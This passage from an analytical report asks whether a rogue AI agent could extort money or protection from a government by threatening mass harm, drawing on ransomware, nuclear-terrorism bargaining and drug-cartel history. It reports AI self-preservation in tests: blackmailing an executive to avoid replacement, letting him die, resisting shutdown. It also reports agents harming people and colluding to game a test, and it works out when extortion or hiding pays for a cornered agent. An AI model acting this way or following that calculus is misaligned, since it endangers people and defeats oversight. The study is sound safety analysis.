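- Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches.

| Source | Period | Victims counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 2026 report | Those with encrypted data | 48% |
| Trent, citing Verizon | 2026 report | Ransomware victims in the breaches studied | about 31% |
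| Computing, citing Chainalysis | 2025 | Ransomware victims generally | 28.8% |
| Hinton, citing GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | Negotiation clients | just under 21% |
| Veeam | Second quarter of 2026 | All Coveware clients | 19% |
| Veeam | Second quarter of 2026 | Coveware clients who suffered only data theft | 15% |

Most of the payment rates that go back further have fallen steeply. Chainalysis's rate was 78.9% in 2022, and Coveware's yearly average fell from about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. The exception is Sophos, whose 48% is close to its four-year average. Sophos also found that 72% of state and local governments paid, the highest share of any sector, so a ministry facing an extortionist has little reason to assume that public bodies are more likely to refuse than companies.

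The gangs' total income has fallen more slowly than the payment rate. According to Trent, Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments in 2025, 8% less than the year before, while the number of claimed attacks rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by almost 40%, and gangs made up for most of that loss by attacking more often.

A gang can also tolerate many refusals. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the average payment by its clients in the second quarter of 2026 was $1,880,612. At a 19% payment rate, that is about $357,000 per attack, including attacks that earned nothing. A few very large payments raised the average, and the median was $150,000. Someone threatening a single catastrophe has no other victims whose payments could make up for a refusal.

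### Why a key sells better than a promise

The greatest advantage of ransomware is that the harm has already happened when the demand arrives. An extortionist who threatens to poison food must commit a much worse crime if the company refuses to pay, and the company may reasonably doubt that he will. A ransomware gang doesn't have to convince its victim that it will follow through, because the files stay locked if it does nothing.

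The gang can also undo some of the harm, so the victim has a definite benefit to pay for. The ministry could justify paying at most $5 million to halve its risk of an outbreak. A hospital company losing $1 million a day would also gain $5 million from a decryption key that ended its outage five days earlier. Its managers know the outage is real and can estimate its daily cost.

Veeam points out that a victim can test a decryption key immediately, whereas one who pays for the deletion of stolen data may receive only a promise in a chat message. If victims are more willing to pay when the harm can be reversed, they should pay less often when attackers only steal data, and they do. The gap among Coveware's clients may be fairly small, though. If half of them had suffered only data theft, about 23% of the others must have paid, compared with 15% of the data-theft group.

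Some victims also pay large sums for promises that nobody can check. The high average payment in the second quarter of 2026 came mainly from data theft, particularly from law firms that paid a gang called Silent Ransom to keep their clients' information secret. Coveware's quarterly report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), published by October, forecasts that the campaign will affect most of America's hundred largest law firms. Victims are more likely to pay when a gang can undo the harm, but a frightened enough victim may pay even when it can't.

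Experience seems to make victims more sceptical. In early 2021 a gang called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organisations without locking their files. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about 25% paid. At the time, many victims could not tell what the gang had taken and saw payment as a way to end the problem. Companies have since seen payment fail to do so. A government receiving its first threat from a rogue agent would lack that experience, as those early victims did.

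The size of the demand also affects whether victims pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang asks mid-sized companies for relatively little and gets paid more often than average. Executives still cite two casino companies that ransomware gangs attacked in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption, as Veeam recounts. The comparison exaggerates how much paying saved, because the company that paid had lost data but kept its business running, so the ransom did not prevent a similar shutdown.

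A ransomware gang that hopes to sell more decryption keys has a reason to supply working ones, and some gangs have built a reputation for doing so. Coveware describes the Dharma ransomware, which various criminals used, as fairly reliable around 2020. A reputation is less informative when victims can't check whether they got what they paid for. Many advisers used to recommend paying the LockBit gang because they expected it to delete stolen data to protect its future income. When police seized its systems in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete.

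A gang may be unable to keep its word even if it intends to. In June 2026 a new gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Klue reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a second criminal group had obtained samples and began making its own threats. Individuals or very small groups made up 17% of attackers in Coveware's second-quarter cases, up from 13% in the first quarter, and Veeam notes that victims have much less of a record by which to judge such attackers.

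Cryptocurrency probably explains part of the difference between the two records. Riolfo needed a bank card and Just needed a bank account, whereas DarkSide received bitcoin without sending anyone to collect it. A poison extortionist asking for cryptocurrency today might do better than the ones in Carus's casebook. But the victim would still be paying for a promise that nothing will happen, and could never be sure the promise was worth anything.

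### Do extortionists retreat when lives are at stake?

The Irish case suggests that extortionists back off when people might die, because the ransom is not worth drawing the attention of a state. Two other cases give this some support. In 2020 a gang locked the computers of the university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently believing it had attacked the university. When the police explained the mistake, the gang gave them the key without payment. After the Colonial attack, DarkSide said it wanted to make money and had not meant to cause problems for society. Within a week it told its partners that it had lost control of its servers and was closing down, partly because of American pressure.

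However, DarkSide closed only after Colonial had paid, and a gang called BlackMatter, which security researchers linked to it, appeared that July. The FBI had counted at least 16 Conti attacks on American health and emergency services in the year before the gang gave Ireland the decryption key. Conti also kept the patients' data, so it gave up only part of its leverage. Ireland had already refused to pay, and Conti may have handed over the key because it no longer expected to be paid for it.

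With BlackCat, attention from the state seems to have made matters worse, because the threat of punishment deters a gang less once it expects to be punished anyway. In December 2023 the FBI seized some of the gang's websites and gave its victims decryption keys. BlackCat responded by telling its partners they could now attack hospitals. By late February 2024, American agencies reported that health organisations had become the most frequent victims on its leak site, and the Change Healthcare attack took place that month.

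Health services remain common targets. They made up 14.1% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, behind only software companies, and Coker reports a significant increase in claimed attacks on healthcare in the third quarter. Coveware notes that hospitals can tolerate little downtime. The danger to patients therefore gives hospitals a reason to pay quickly, but it also attracts the police.

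The poison cases fit the rule somewhat better. The Monster with 21 Faces put warning labels on its cyanide, and Kerr let his deadline pass. But Kerr probably never meant to poison anyone, so his case is evidence of bluffing rather than backing down. Ransomware gangs sometimes back down under pressure from a state, but they can hand over a decryption key, change their name and attack someone else a few months later. None of these steps would stop an epidemic that an extortionist had started.

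## Can the threat of mass harm buy protection from a state?

Criminals have sometimes won protection from a state through violence. The clearest case is Colombia, where drug traffickers bombed and kidnapped people until a new constitution banned their extradition in 1991. Nobody is publicly known to have won protection by threatening a single catastrophe, but Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, thought that terrorists with a nuclear bomb would try. His argument is relevant to the second demand in the invented case, that the police leave the agent's accounts alone.

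### Schelling's argument

In a Wall Street Journal article, Schelling (2005) argued that a group building a nuclear bomb would need at least six highly qualified scientists, who would work in seclusion for weeks or months with little to talk about except what the bomb was for. He thought they would conclude that exploding it would use up their one great asset, whereas a threat could keep "a major nation at bay" for as long as they had the bomb. He believed they could prove they had it without setting it off, which would give them something like the status of a nation. He suggested that they might threaten military targets rather than cities.

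Schelling was reasoning from how governments had used nuclear weapons for sixty years, which was for influence rather than on battlefields. He thought Soviet weapons had kept NATO from intervening in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. *Schelling on Who Will Have the Bomb?*, extracts from an essay in his 1984 collection *Choice and Consequence*, makes the comparison more bluntly, saying that "passive terrorism on a grand scale we call 'deterrence'" and that we call it blackmail when it is directed at us. He expected that a group with the money and discipline to build a bomb would think harder about its use than the small groups then in the news, which had "more passion than perseverance".

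Schelling was less sure of this than the quotations suggest. In his 2005 argument, as quoted in *The Nuclear Taboo*, he writes "I hope they will conclude" that influence is the best use. In 1982 he also forecast that an organisation other than a government might acquire nuclear weapons in the 1980s or, failing that, the 1990s. Farley's *Nuclear Terrorism* quotes him admitting in 2011 that no such group was known to have acquired one. The failed forecast is little evidence of what a group would do with a bomb, and *Schelling on nuclear terrorism* (2011) quotes him that same year still arguing that a bomb's makers would think an explosion a "waste".

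The argument depends on many people having months to talk. A group that stole a finished bomb could skip that discussion, and a leader could ignore his scientists.

### A bomb that nobody can see

In *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, Ellingsen (2009) considers what a group should do once it has a working bomb. He is much more doubtful than Schelling that the group could safely prove it has one. People would disbelieve the group at first, and a sample of nuclear material could help investigators narrow their search, as the proof at Wilmington did.

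In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent" and would use them if America used such weapons first. He offered no proof, and Ellingsen knows of no serious analyst who believed him. The United States had already been bombing Afghanistan for a month and continued to do so.

Even a group that proved its claim would have trouble staying protected. Ellingsen argues that no government would accept a bomb of unknown safety in one of its cities for years, so it would eventually try to remove it. If a secret search had a 5% chance of finding the bomb each month, the government would have about a 46% chance of finding it within a year and an 84% chance within three. The group could threaten to set off the bomb if anyone looked for it, but it might not notice a careful search, and an explosion would leave the group without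 protection.

The threat might work for longer if the group kept the bomb in an area it controls and threatened targets nearby. But Ellingsen points out that many of the dead might then belong to the population the group says it is defending. Announcing the bomb might also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

In the RAND Corporation paper *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1979) identified a further problem with any bargain over a nuclear device. If the terrorists keep the device after getting what they asked for, they can make another demand, so the government has less reason to yield. But if they hand it over, they can no longer enforce the government's promise to change a policy. The problem is worst for a group that wants protection, because a promise to leave the group alone is worth something only while the group can punish a breach.

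### When would a government give way?

Ellingsen models the government's choice as a signalling game, in which one side responds to a message without knowing what kind of sender it came from. Here, the government doesn't know whether the group has a bomb. A group with a bomb either threatens or attacks without warning, while a group without one can only threaten or do nothing. If the group makes a threat, the government can dismiss it, concede, or use force to find and stop the bomb.

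Let ρ be the chance that the bomb is real, f the chance that force stops it, L the loss from an explosion and C the cost of the concession. If the group wants the concession more than the explosion, and will give up the bomb to get it, conceding is better than force when

ρ × (1 − f) × L > C.

This condition resembles the earlier one for paying a ransom, except that the alternative to conceding is a search rather than a simple refusal. Ellingsen cites an estimate that a 10-kiloton bomb in New York would cause more than $1 trillion in direct economic losses. If L is $1 trillion and force has an even chance of working, a government should make a concession that costs it $5 billion when it thinks the bomb is more than 1% likely to be real. For a concession as costly as abandoning a war, say $100 billion, the threshold rises to 20%.

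If the group would set off the bomb anyway, conceding achieves nothing and force is always better. Ellingsen thinks governments will usually assume this, because a group has to persuade them both that it would kill a hundred thousand people and that it would keep its word if they conceded. He therefore considers a no-concessions policy sensible for nuclear threats. A group that expects force does better to attack without warning, since a threat only alerts the searchers. For the victim, a threat is still better than a surprise attack because there is time to respond. Schelling similarly said, in a talk reported in *The Vital Thomas Schelling*, that blackmail was better than bombs going off.

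Ellingsen's result depends on his assumption that the group gains from the explosion itself. He leaves out groups that would lose from mass killing, because governments would doubt their threats even if the bomb were real. A group that wants the explosion cannot credibly promise to hold back once its demands are met. The agent in the invented case doesn't want to carry out its threat, so a deal with it is at least conceivable, but the ministry has more reason to think it is bluffing.

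Marrs (1994) reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Terrorism*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Nuclear states hold back because each can strike the other. Marrs argues that a hidden group, with no cities to lose, could carry out its threats safely and that governments would have to believe them. He imagines two armed men standing in line who can fire only forwards. The man behind can order the man in front to shoot himself in the foot, and the man in front cannot threaten him in return.

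Schelling argued in 1982 that terrorists, like states, would find deterrence easier than compellence, because deterrence has no deadline and the victim only has to keep doing nothing. Marrs thinks that safety from retaliation makes compellence almost as easy as deterrence. But that safety only makes a threat less risky to carry out. It gives the group no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal, and it doesn't assure victims that they will be spared if they comply, which they must expect before they will give in. Marrs accepts that giving in might not prevent the catastrophe or further demands, and that a group is safe only while it stays hidden.

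He borrows a scenario from 1977 in which a group calling itself the World Peace Brigade orders the United States to renounce all its defence agreements and cut its forces to 75,000 within a year. Jenkins's answer to demands on this scale was that a government is unlikely to agree to "liquidate itself", even under a nuclear threat.

### What nuclear weapons have won for states

Most of the evidence about what nuclear weapons can achieve comes from states, the only actors known to have had them. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) covers more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state tried to make another do something. Nuclear states were no more likely than other states to succeed. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that nuclear states succeeded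 10 times (20%), compared with a 32% success rate for states without nuclear weapons. When only the threatening state had the bomb, it succeeded 16% of the time.

Ten successes at a rate of 20% means about 50 threats, few enough that the 12-point gap could be due to chance. The figures therefore do not show that having nuclear weapons makes a threat weaker. It is safer to conclude that if nuclear weapons help with compellence, the effect is too small to show up in this record.

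Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when the weapon can seize what is in dispute or punish the victim without much harm to the attacker. Nuclear weapons do neither. A disease would not help an agent seize money or servers either, and using it could well get the agent destroyed. *Standoffs*, a chapter of the later book, describes the opposing view that the victim should give in, because few issues short of a country's survival are worth suffering a nuclear attack for. It also notes that states making such demands have rarely mentioned their nuclear weapons explicitly.

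Critics have questioned whether success rates can settle the matter. If nuclear states ask for a whole province and other states for one town, equal success rates would hide a large advantage. Sechser's own bargaining model predicts that powerful states will ask for more. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Beardsley adds that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison. He also questions which state was counted as the challenger in some cases, including the Cuban missile crisis.

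Matthew Kroenig published a rival study in the same issue of the journal. He studied crises between nuclear states rather than individual threats, and found that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win. The American think tank CNAS (2014) compared the two studies.

The newest reply separates threats that a government could see coming from those that surprised it. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a draft paper by Downes and Glaser (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time. In a crisis that builds slowly, a government that expects to lose can settle early. Those that don't settle are evenly matched, so the result depends on what they signal to each other during the crisis. If the threat is a surprise, the victim has had no chance to settle, and a large nuclear advantage should help the threatener. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear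 Compellent Threats*, argues that both sides of the debate have neglected this difference.

A threat from an unknown AI agent would come as a surprise, so the poor record of threats between states may understate its chances of success. But the agent would first have to prove that its weapon exists, which nuclear states usually don't have to do.

Nuclear weapons can also matter when nobody threatens to use them. Bracken (2017), in *Blackmail Under a Nuclear Umbrella*, distinguishes nuclear blackmail from "blackmail in a nuclear context", in which everybody worries about where a crisis might lead. He accepts that the first may well fail, but expects more of the second. Similarly, police who believed that an agent could cause an outbreak might hesitate to close its accounts even if it had not yet demanded anything.

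Bracken also points out that great powers often pressure their own allies. To end the Vietnam War, the United States threatened to cut off military aid to South Vietnam unless it accepted the peace terms. A government that had promised to leave an agent alone would have a motive to pressure any other country whose police were about to seize the agent's servers.

The agent's demand for protection is closer to deterrence than to compellence, and Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence. Threats are also easier to believe when the survival of whoever makes them is at stake, as the agent's is in a takedown. The record of compellence is therefore better evidence about the agent's chances of getting money than about its chances of being left alone.

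### How traffickers stopped extradition

Colombia's cocaine traffickers feared extradition to the United States because they could bribe or frighten Colombian judges and jailers, but not American ones. Pablo Escobar of the Medellín cartel and his allies called themselves the Extraditables and said they preferred a grave in Colombia to a prison cell in the United States.

Colombian drug traffickers' violence at first made extradition more likely. President Belisario Betancur had refused to extradite Colombians, but he changed his mind after gunmen killed his justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, in April 1984. Traffickers then threatened and murdered judges, and in December 1986 the supreme court struck down the law that approved the extradition treaty. In August 1989 gunmen killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become the next president, and President Virgilio Barco brought extradition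 back by emergency decree. The traffickers responded with a bombing campaign. That November a bomb destroyed an Avianca airliner and killed all 107 people on board, and in December a truck bomb killed dozens at the headquarters of the security service in Bogotá.

In 1990 the Extraditables began kidnapping journalists and relatives of politicians. The new president, César Gaviria, offered traffickers who surrendered and confessed a trial in Colombia and a shorter sentence, but Escobar held out for a stronger guarantee. On June 19, 1991, an elected assembly that was rewriting the constitution voted 51 to 13 to ban the extradition of Colombians by birth. Escobar, who had freed his last hostages a month earlier, surrendered the same day and moved into a prison built for him outside Medellín.

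It is hard to know how many of the 51 votes the violence won. Many Colombians opposed extradition as an insult to national sovereignty, and the traffickers also paid bribes. Their rivals in Cali relied much more on bribery and got the same protection.

Escobar's arrangement with the government lasted only thirteen months. He ran his business from the prison and had associates murdered there. When the government tried to move him in July 1992, he escaped, and the police killed him in December 1993. The extradition ban, which covered every Colombian, stayed in force for more than six years, until Congress amended the constitution in December 1997.

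### The Mafia's bombs

The Sicilian Mafia gained much less from its bombings. In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of more than 300 mafiosi from a mass trial in Palermo. The Mafia's leader, Salvatore Riina, had the judge Giovanni Falcone killed in May and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July. The government sent soldiers to Sicily and placed Mafia prisoners under a strict regime, known as 41-bis after an article of the prison law, to stop them running the organisation from their cells.

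The police caught Salvatore Riina, the head of the Sicilian Mafia, in January 1993. That spring and summer the Mafia's remaining leaders bombed Florence, Milan and Rome, killing ten people and damaging churches and the Uffizi gallery. One of their aims was to make the state relax 41-bis, the strict prison regime used for mafiosi. In November the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let the regime lapse for more than 300 prisoners. He said in 2010 that he had made the decision alone, hoping to prevent more bombings.

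Prosecutors suspected a secret negotiation and put several former officials on trial, but their acquittal became final in 2023. If Conso's account is right, the Mafia won a concession without any bargain, because a minister feared what it might do next.

The leaders gained little from it. Parliament made 41-bis permanent in 2002, and Riina was still under it when he died in custody in 2017. After a failed attempt to bomb police officers at a Rome stadium in early 1994, the Mafia gave up this kind of attack and tried to avoid attention.

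### When violence changes what a state does

Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist, compares traffickers' wars with the state in Colombia, Mexico and Rio de Janeiro in his book *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017). Unlike most rebels, who try to take over the government, traffickers want to change how it treats them. Lessing calls attacks meant to change a law or policy "violent lobbying". Traffickers can also threaten the officials who enforce the law, so that a policeman or judge who might have refused a bribe takes it.

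Lessing's explanation for the violence centres on whether a crackdown depends on how traffickers behave. Let g be what a group expects to gain by attacking the state, Kᵥ the punishment it expects if it does, and K₀ the punishment it expects if it trades quietly. Attacking pays if

g > Kᵥ − K₀.

If the state cracks down on every trafficker as hard as it can, Kᵥ and K₀ are equal, and even a small gain makes violence worthwhile. A state that saves its harshest measures for groups that kill gives the others a reason to stay quiet. The groups that murdered judges in Sicily and Galán in Colombia suffered for it, but they already expected long sentences or extradition, so they had less to lose than a quiet trafficker would.

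A rogue agent could be in a similar position. A takedown is the worst thing a state can do to it, and if every rogue agent can expect one, an agent that threatens an outbreak faces little extra punishment. The state could punish threats more heavily relative to staying quiet by leaving quiet agents alone, but only when it meets the condition for tolerating them. Going after the most dangerous agents first, as governments do in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, would have some of the same effect and be easier to defend in public.

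### Who can hold a truce?

A truce needs somebody on each side who can stop the harm, and each side must be able to tell when the other breaks the truce. The Colombian government knew who Escobar was. He could order his men to stop planting bombs and release their hostages, and everyone could see whether they had obeyed. When he broke the terms of his imprisonment, the government found out and acted. The Sicilian bosses could also call off a bombing campaign. The ministry in the invented case does not know how many copies of the agent would have to obey an order to stop.

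Both groups also had places to hide and people who would help them. Escobar paid for housing and football pitches in poor parts of Medellín, and in 1982 voters elected him as an alternate member of Congress. The Mafia had cultivated politicians for generations. Allies like these can argue for a concession in public, or warn a fugitive that the police are coming. A rogue agent might pay people to do the same, but a hosting company that finds a false name on an account has no particular reason to protect the customer.

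The traffickers' demand was easy to turn into law because banning extradition took a single article, and a delegate could vote for it on grounds of sovereignty without admitting that he was afraid of Escobar. A parliament could hardly pass a law to protect a single AI agent that was threatening to cause an epidemic. The agent would probably have to settle for a private promise from the police, which the next government could drop.

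The traffickers could also respond to a broken promise with another kidnapping or bomb. An agent that can cause only one outbreak has no comparable response if the police break a promise by closing one of its accounts, and ignoring the breach would encourage further breaches.

Nuclear states have kept the peace for decades partly because each knows where the other's borders are. An AI agent has no borders, and would be asking the state to leave alone accounts held under false names. To get that protection, it would have to identify the accounts, which would give the police a list of what to seize. It could instead demand that the police stop investigating suspicious accounts altogether, but that would protect ordinary criminals too, and the government could not keep such an order secret for long.

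## Would a rogue agent gain by making such a threat?

A rogue agent that wants money would usually do better to earn it quietly. A threat makes more sense for an agent that the police have already found and that has nowhere else to go. Some agents might make threats that gain them nothing. There is little direct evidence, because nobody has reported an AI system threatening mass harm for its own ends. But AI systems have attempted ordinary extortion in a criminal campaign and blackmail in many tests.

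### An agent that lost the key

JadePuffer is the name that the security company Sysdig gave to the ransomware operation, made public in July 2026, in which an agent wrote its own ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes how the agent broke into a database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records (settings that other programs need to run) and left a demand for bitcoin. When one of its logins failed, it worked out a fix in 31 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, reported that no human was at the keyboard. This fairly describes the break-in, but Sizov reported that a person had chosen the victim and supplied the servers, so the agent was a criminal's tool rather than a rogue agent.

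Paying would not have brought the records back. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it to anyone. It then deleted the original records, and later whole databases. The agent claimed in a code comment that the data was safe on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy there.

Even the payment address may have been wrong. It appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have repeated it from its training data. It is also a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether it belonged to the attacker or to a stranger. If it belonged to a stranger, the attacker would have received nothing even if a victim paid in full.

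In the earlier condition for paying, p and q were both 100%, because the victim had lost the records whether or not it paid. No ransom was therefore worth paying. But the note did not mention that the key was missing, and a victim who believed the note might well have paid. This deception is hard to repeat, which is why human gangs that want future victims to pay try to supply working keys.

Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that after Sysdig published its findings, JadePuffer returned with a program that locks files so that the operator's private key can open them. The operator could now sell victims a way to recover their files. The program's targets include trained AI models, which Clark estimates would each cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild. Clark thinks the change is consistent with an operator investing in better tools between attacks. The operator would presumably also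 have kept any ransom. JadePuffer is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out extortion, but little evidence of whether an agent would want to.

### Blackmail in tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants in invented firms. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the best-known version, in which the model learned from the firm's emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Across five leading models from different companies, the rate ranged from 79% to 96%. In one email, Claude told Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

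The set-up left the models few alternatives. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, so the model could either accept its replacement or harm him. Salib does not think 96% of AI assistants in real offices would blackmail their managers, and expects many would try persuasion first. When the scenario contained no threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone. The tests are therefore evidence about agents that face a threat and have few other options, not about agents in general.

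Blackmailing Kyle was also easy. The model could carry out its threat by sending an email, and writing to Kyle revealed nothing about itself because he already knew where it was running. A hidden agent that threatens an outbreak would find its threat harder to carry out, and would reveal something about itself by making it.

In a harsher version, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to emergency services. On average, models cancelled it about 60% of the time. An agent that can prevent its shutdown by letting the person responsible die doesn't need to bargain with him.

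Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. It is less clear how far the improvement over earlier models extends beyond the test. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero for blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

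The models may also recognise that they are being tested. In a report quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 often recognised these scenarios as tests and that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency. In the 2025 experiments, models blackmailed less when they suspected the situation was fake, so a perfect score may overstate how well a model would behave in a real one.

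At least one agent has tried to coerce a real person. When a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). As in the blackmail tests, the agent could do the harm just by writing.

### Extortion for computing power

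An agent might also demand the resources it needs instead of money. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 scenarios for testing AI agents in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, including one called "reverse resource extortion". In this scenario, the agent has little computing power and few permissions, and its task is to extract the contents of an important archive. The "expected risky behaviour" is that the agent encrypts the archive, deletes the readable original and leaves a note demanding more privileges and access to better AI services.

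This describes what the testers were looking for, not something a model did. Huang and colleagues ran 20 variations of each scenario on 13 models. They counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful action and a monitoring program missed it. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases on average, but that figure combines all 20 scenarios and is not a rate for extortion alone. Some scenarios also push the model towards misconduct. In one, the instructions tell an agent that analyses malware to keep a hidden copy of the malware.

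### Quieter ways to earn

A capable agent can make money without threatening anyone. Lynch and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs an office shop at a profit. A dishonest agent could commit small frauds or steal computing power. Clark notes that running an agent on stolen credentials costs an attacker almost nothing. An agent with such low running costs has little need for a ransom.

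The choice depends largely on how long the agent could expect to go on earning. Suppose it makes y dollars a month quietly, and that each month the police have a chance h of stopping it. On average it will earn y/h before they do. If it makes a threat, it has a chance w of receiving a ransom D, but the monthly chance of a takedown rises to H. The threat is worth making if

w × D > y/h − y/H.

The right-hand side is the quiet income that the agent gives up by drawing attention to itself.

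The following examples use invented figures. The agent earns $50,000 a month and considers demanding $5 million. If it makes the threat, the government has a 50% chance each month of stopping it.

| The agent's situation | Monthly chance of takedown if it stays quiet | Expected future income if it stays quiet | Expected future income after a threat, without the ransom | Chance of payment needed |
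|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 2% | $2.5 million | $100,000 | 48% |
| Hidden, with income growing by 1% a month | 2% | $4.9 million | $101,000 | 96% |
| Police closing in | 25% | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2% |

By most counts, fewer than a third of ransomware victims pay, even though many could get a working key by doing so. Both hidden agents should therefore stay quiet. The second has especially good reason to, because even slow growth makes its future income worth almost as much as the whole ransom.

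The strongest financial argument for making a threat is that a government can pay much more than a fraud victim. If the first agent demanded $50 million, it would need only about a 5% chance of payment. But a government is also more likely to refuse a larger demand, because paying would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile.

An agent willing to extort could also choose ordinary ransomware. Coveware's clients paid an average of about $357,000 per attack. At that rate, seven attacks would bring in as much as the first agent expects to earn in its whole future. Coveware's clients may be richer than most victims, so an agent might need many more attacks. But it could spread them over many companies, and none would alarm a government as much as the threat of an epidemic.

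A rogue agent cannot be arrested when it collects the money, which gives it a clear advantage over most human extortionists on record. This makes every kind of extortion safer for it, including kinds that threaten less harm. But it may struggle to keep the money, since American investigators recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline paid.

### When the agent has little to lose

The agent in the last row of the table expects to earn only another $200,000, so even a 2% chance of a $5 million ransom would make the threat worthwhile. Like Lessing's traffickers, the agent has little reason not to make it.

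Agents with little to lose took larger risks during the Hugging Face attack. METR found that some agents sought out others with little of their working budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The agents who were persuaded gave up a test score to help the group cheat, which is a much smaller matter than threatening a government.

A cornered rogue agent may do better to move elsewhere than to make a threat. The blackmail tests largely ruled out escape, but the agent in the invented case might be able to rent a server from a fifth hosting company, which would cost some money but not alert anyone. A threat becomes attractive only if the police can close accounts faster than the agent can open new ones.

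The agent also has to know that a takedown is coming. If it loses all its servers at once, it has no chance to make a threat. A threat is most likely when the police have closed some of the agent's accounts and it can see that they are looking for the rest, as in the invented case.

### Asking for protection

The demand for protection makes sense for fewer agents than the demand for money. The first hidden agent in the table has only a 2% monthly chance of losing its servers, so it already has most of the protection it would be asking for. Asking the police to leave it alone would also reveal that it exists.

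An agent that the police are closing in on has already lost that secrecy. If a bargain cut its monthly chance of a takedown from 25% to 2%, its expected future income would rise from $200,000 to $2.5 million. Requests for protection should therefore come mainly from agents that somebody has already found. A hidden agent can ask for money without revealing which accounts it uses, although the letter still reveals that it exists.

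The agent in the invented case is already being pursued, so it makes more sense for it to ask for protection than for money. A ransom would be of little use to the agent if it had no servers left to run on.

This reasoning assumes that the agent tries to keep running. A common argument is that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, some of which, such as respect for what people want, could count against resisting shutdown. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs those goals.

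Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence limited. He discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, two of them resisted in 2% of runs or fewer, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted in 72%. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, the models stopped resisting.

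Some resistance may come from how companies train agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests agents might seize extra computing power because developers reward them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent trained this way might demand protection simply because it hadn't finished a task.

These results may understate how strongly rogue agents would resist, since an agent that stops on request is not rogue. Among agents that escape control, those that make no effort to keep running will tend to disappear sooner, when a bill goes unpaid or the police close an account. Agents that resist will therefore make up an unusually large share of those still running months later.

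### What the harm would do to the agent

Carrying out the threat could harm the agent itself, because it needs electricity, servers, internet connections and people to maintain them. A blackout might shut down the data centre it was running in. The agent could target a region where it had no servers, but it might not know how far the blackout would spread. An epidemic would be even harder to confine, and a severe one would keep engineers and data-centre staff away from work.

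Future agents may depend less on cloud companies. Anthropic has said that small AI models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as televisions and smart ovens. An agent running on thousands of these devices could survive losing a hosting account, but it would still need a working electricity supply.

A disaster could also defeat the agent's own goal. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, though he means one that destroys humanity's future, which is far worse than a single outbreak. A smaller disaster could still be counterproductive. In several of Anthropic's tests, the model was assigned the goal of promoting American industry, which an epidemic in the United States would harm.

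These losses are a reason not to carry out a threat. They discourage bluffing much less, since an agent that never intends to cause a blackout doesn't have to worry about losing its own electricity. But an agent that bluffs still gives up its secrecy, and the figures in the table apply to both bluffs and real threats.

### The cost to other agents

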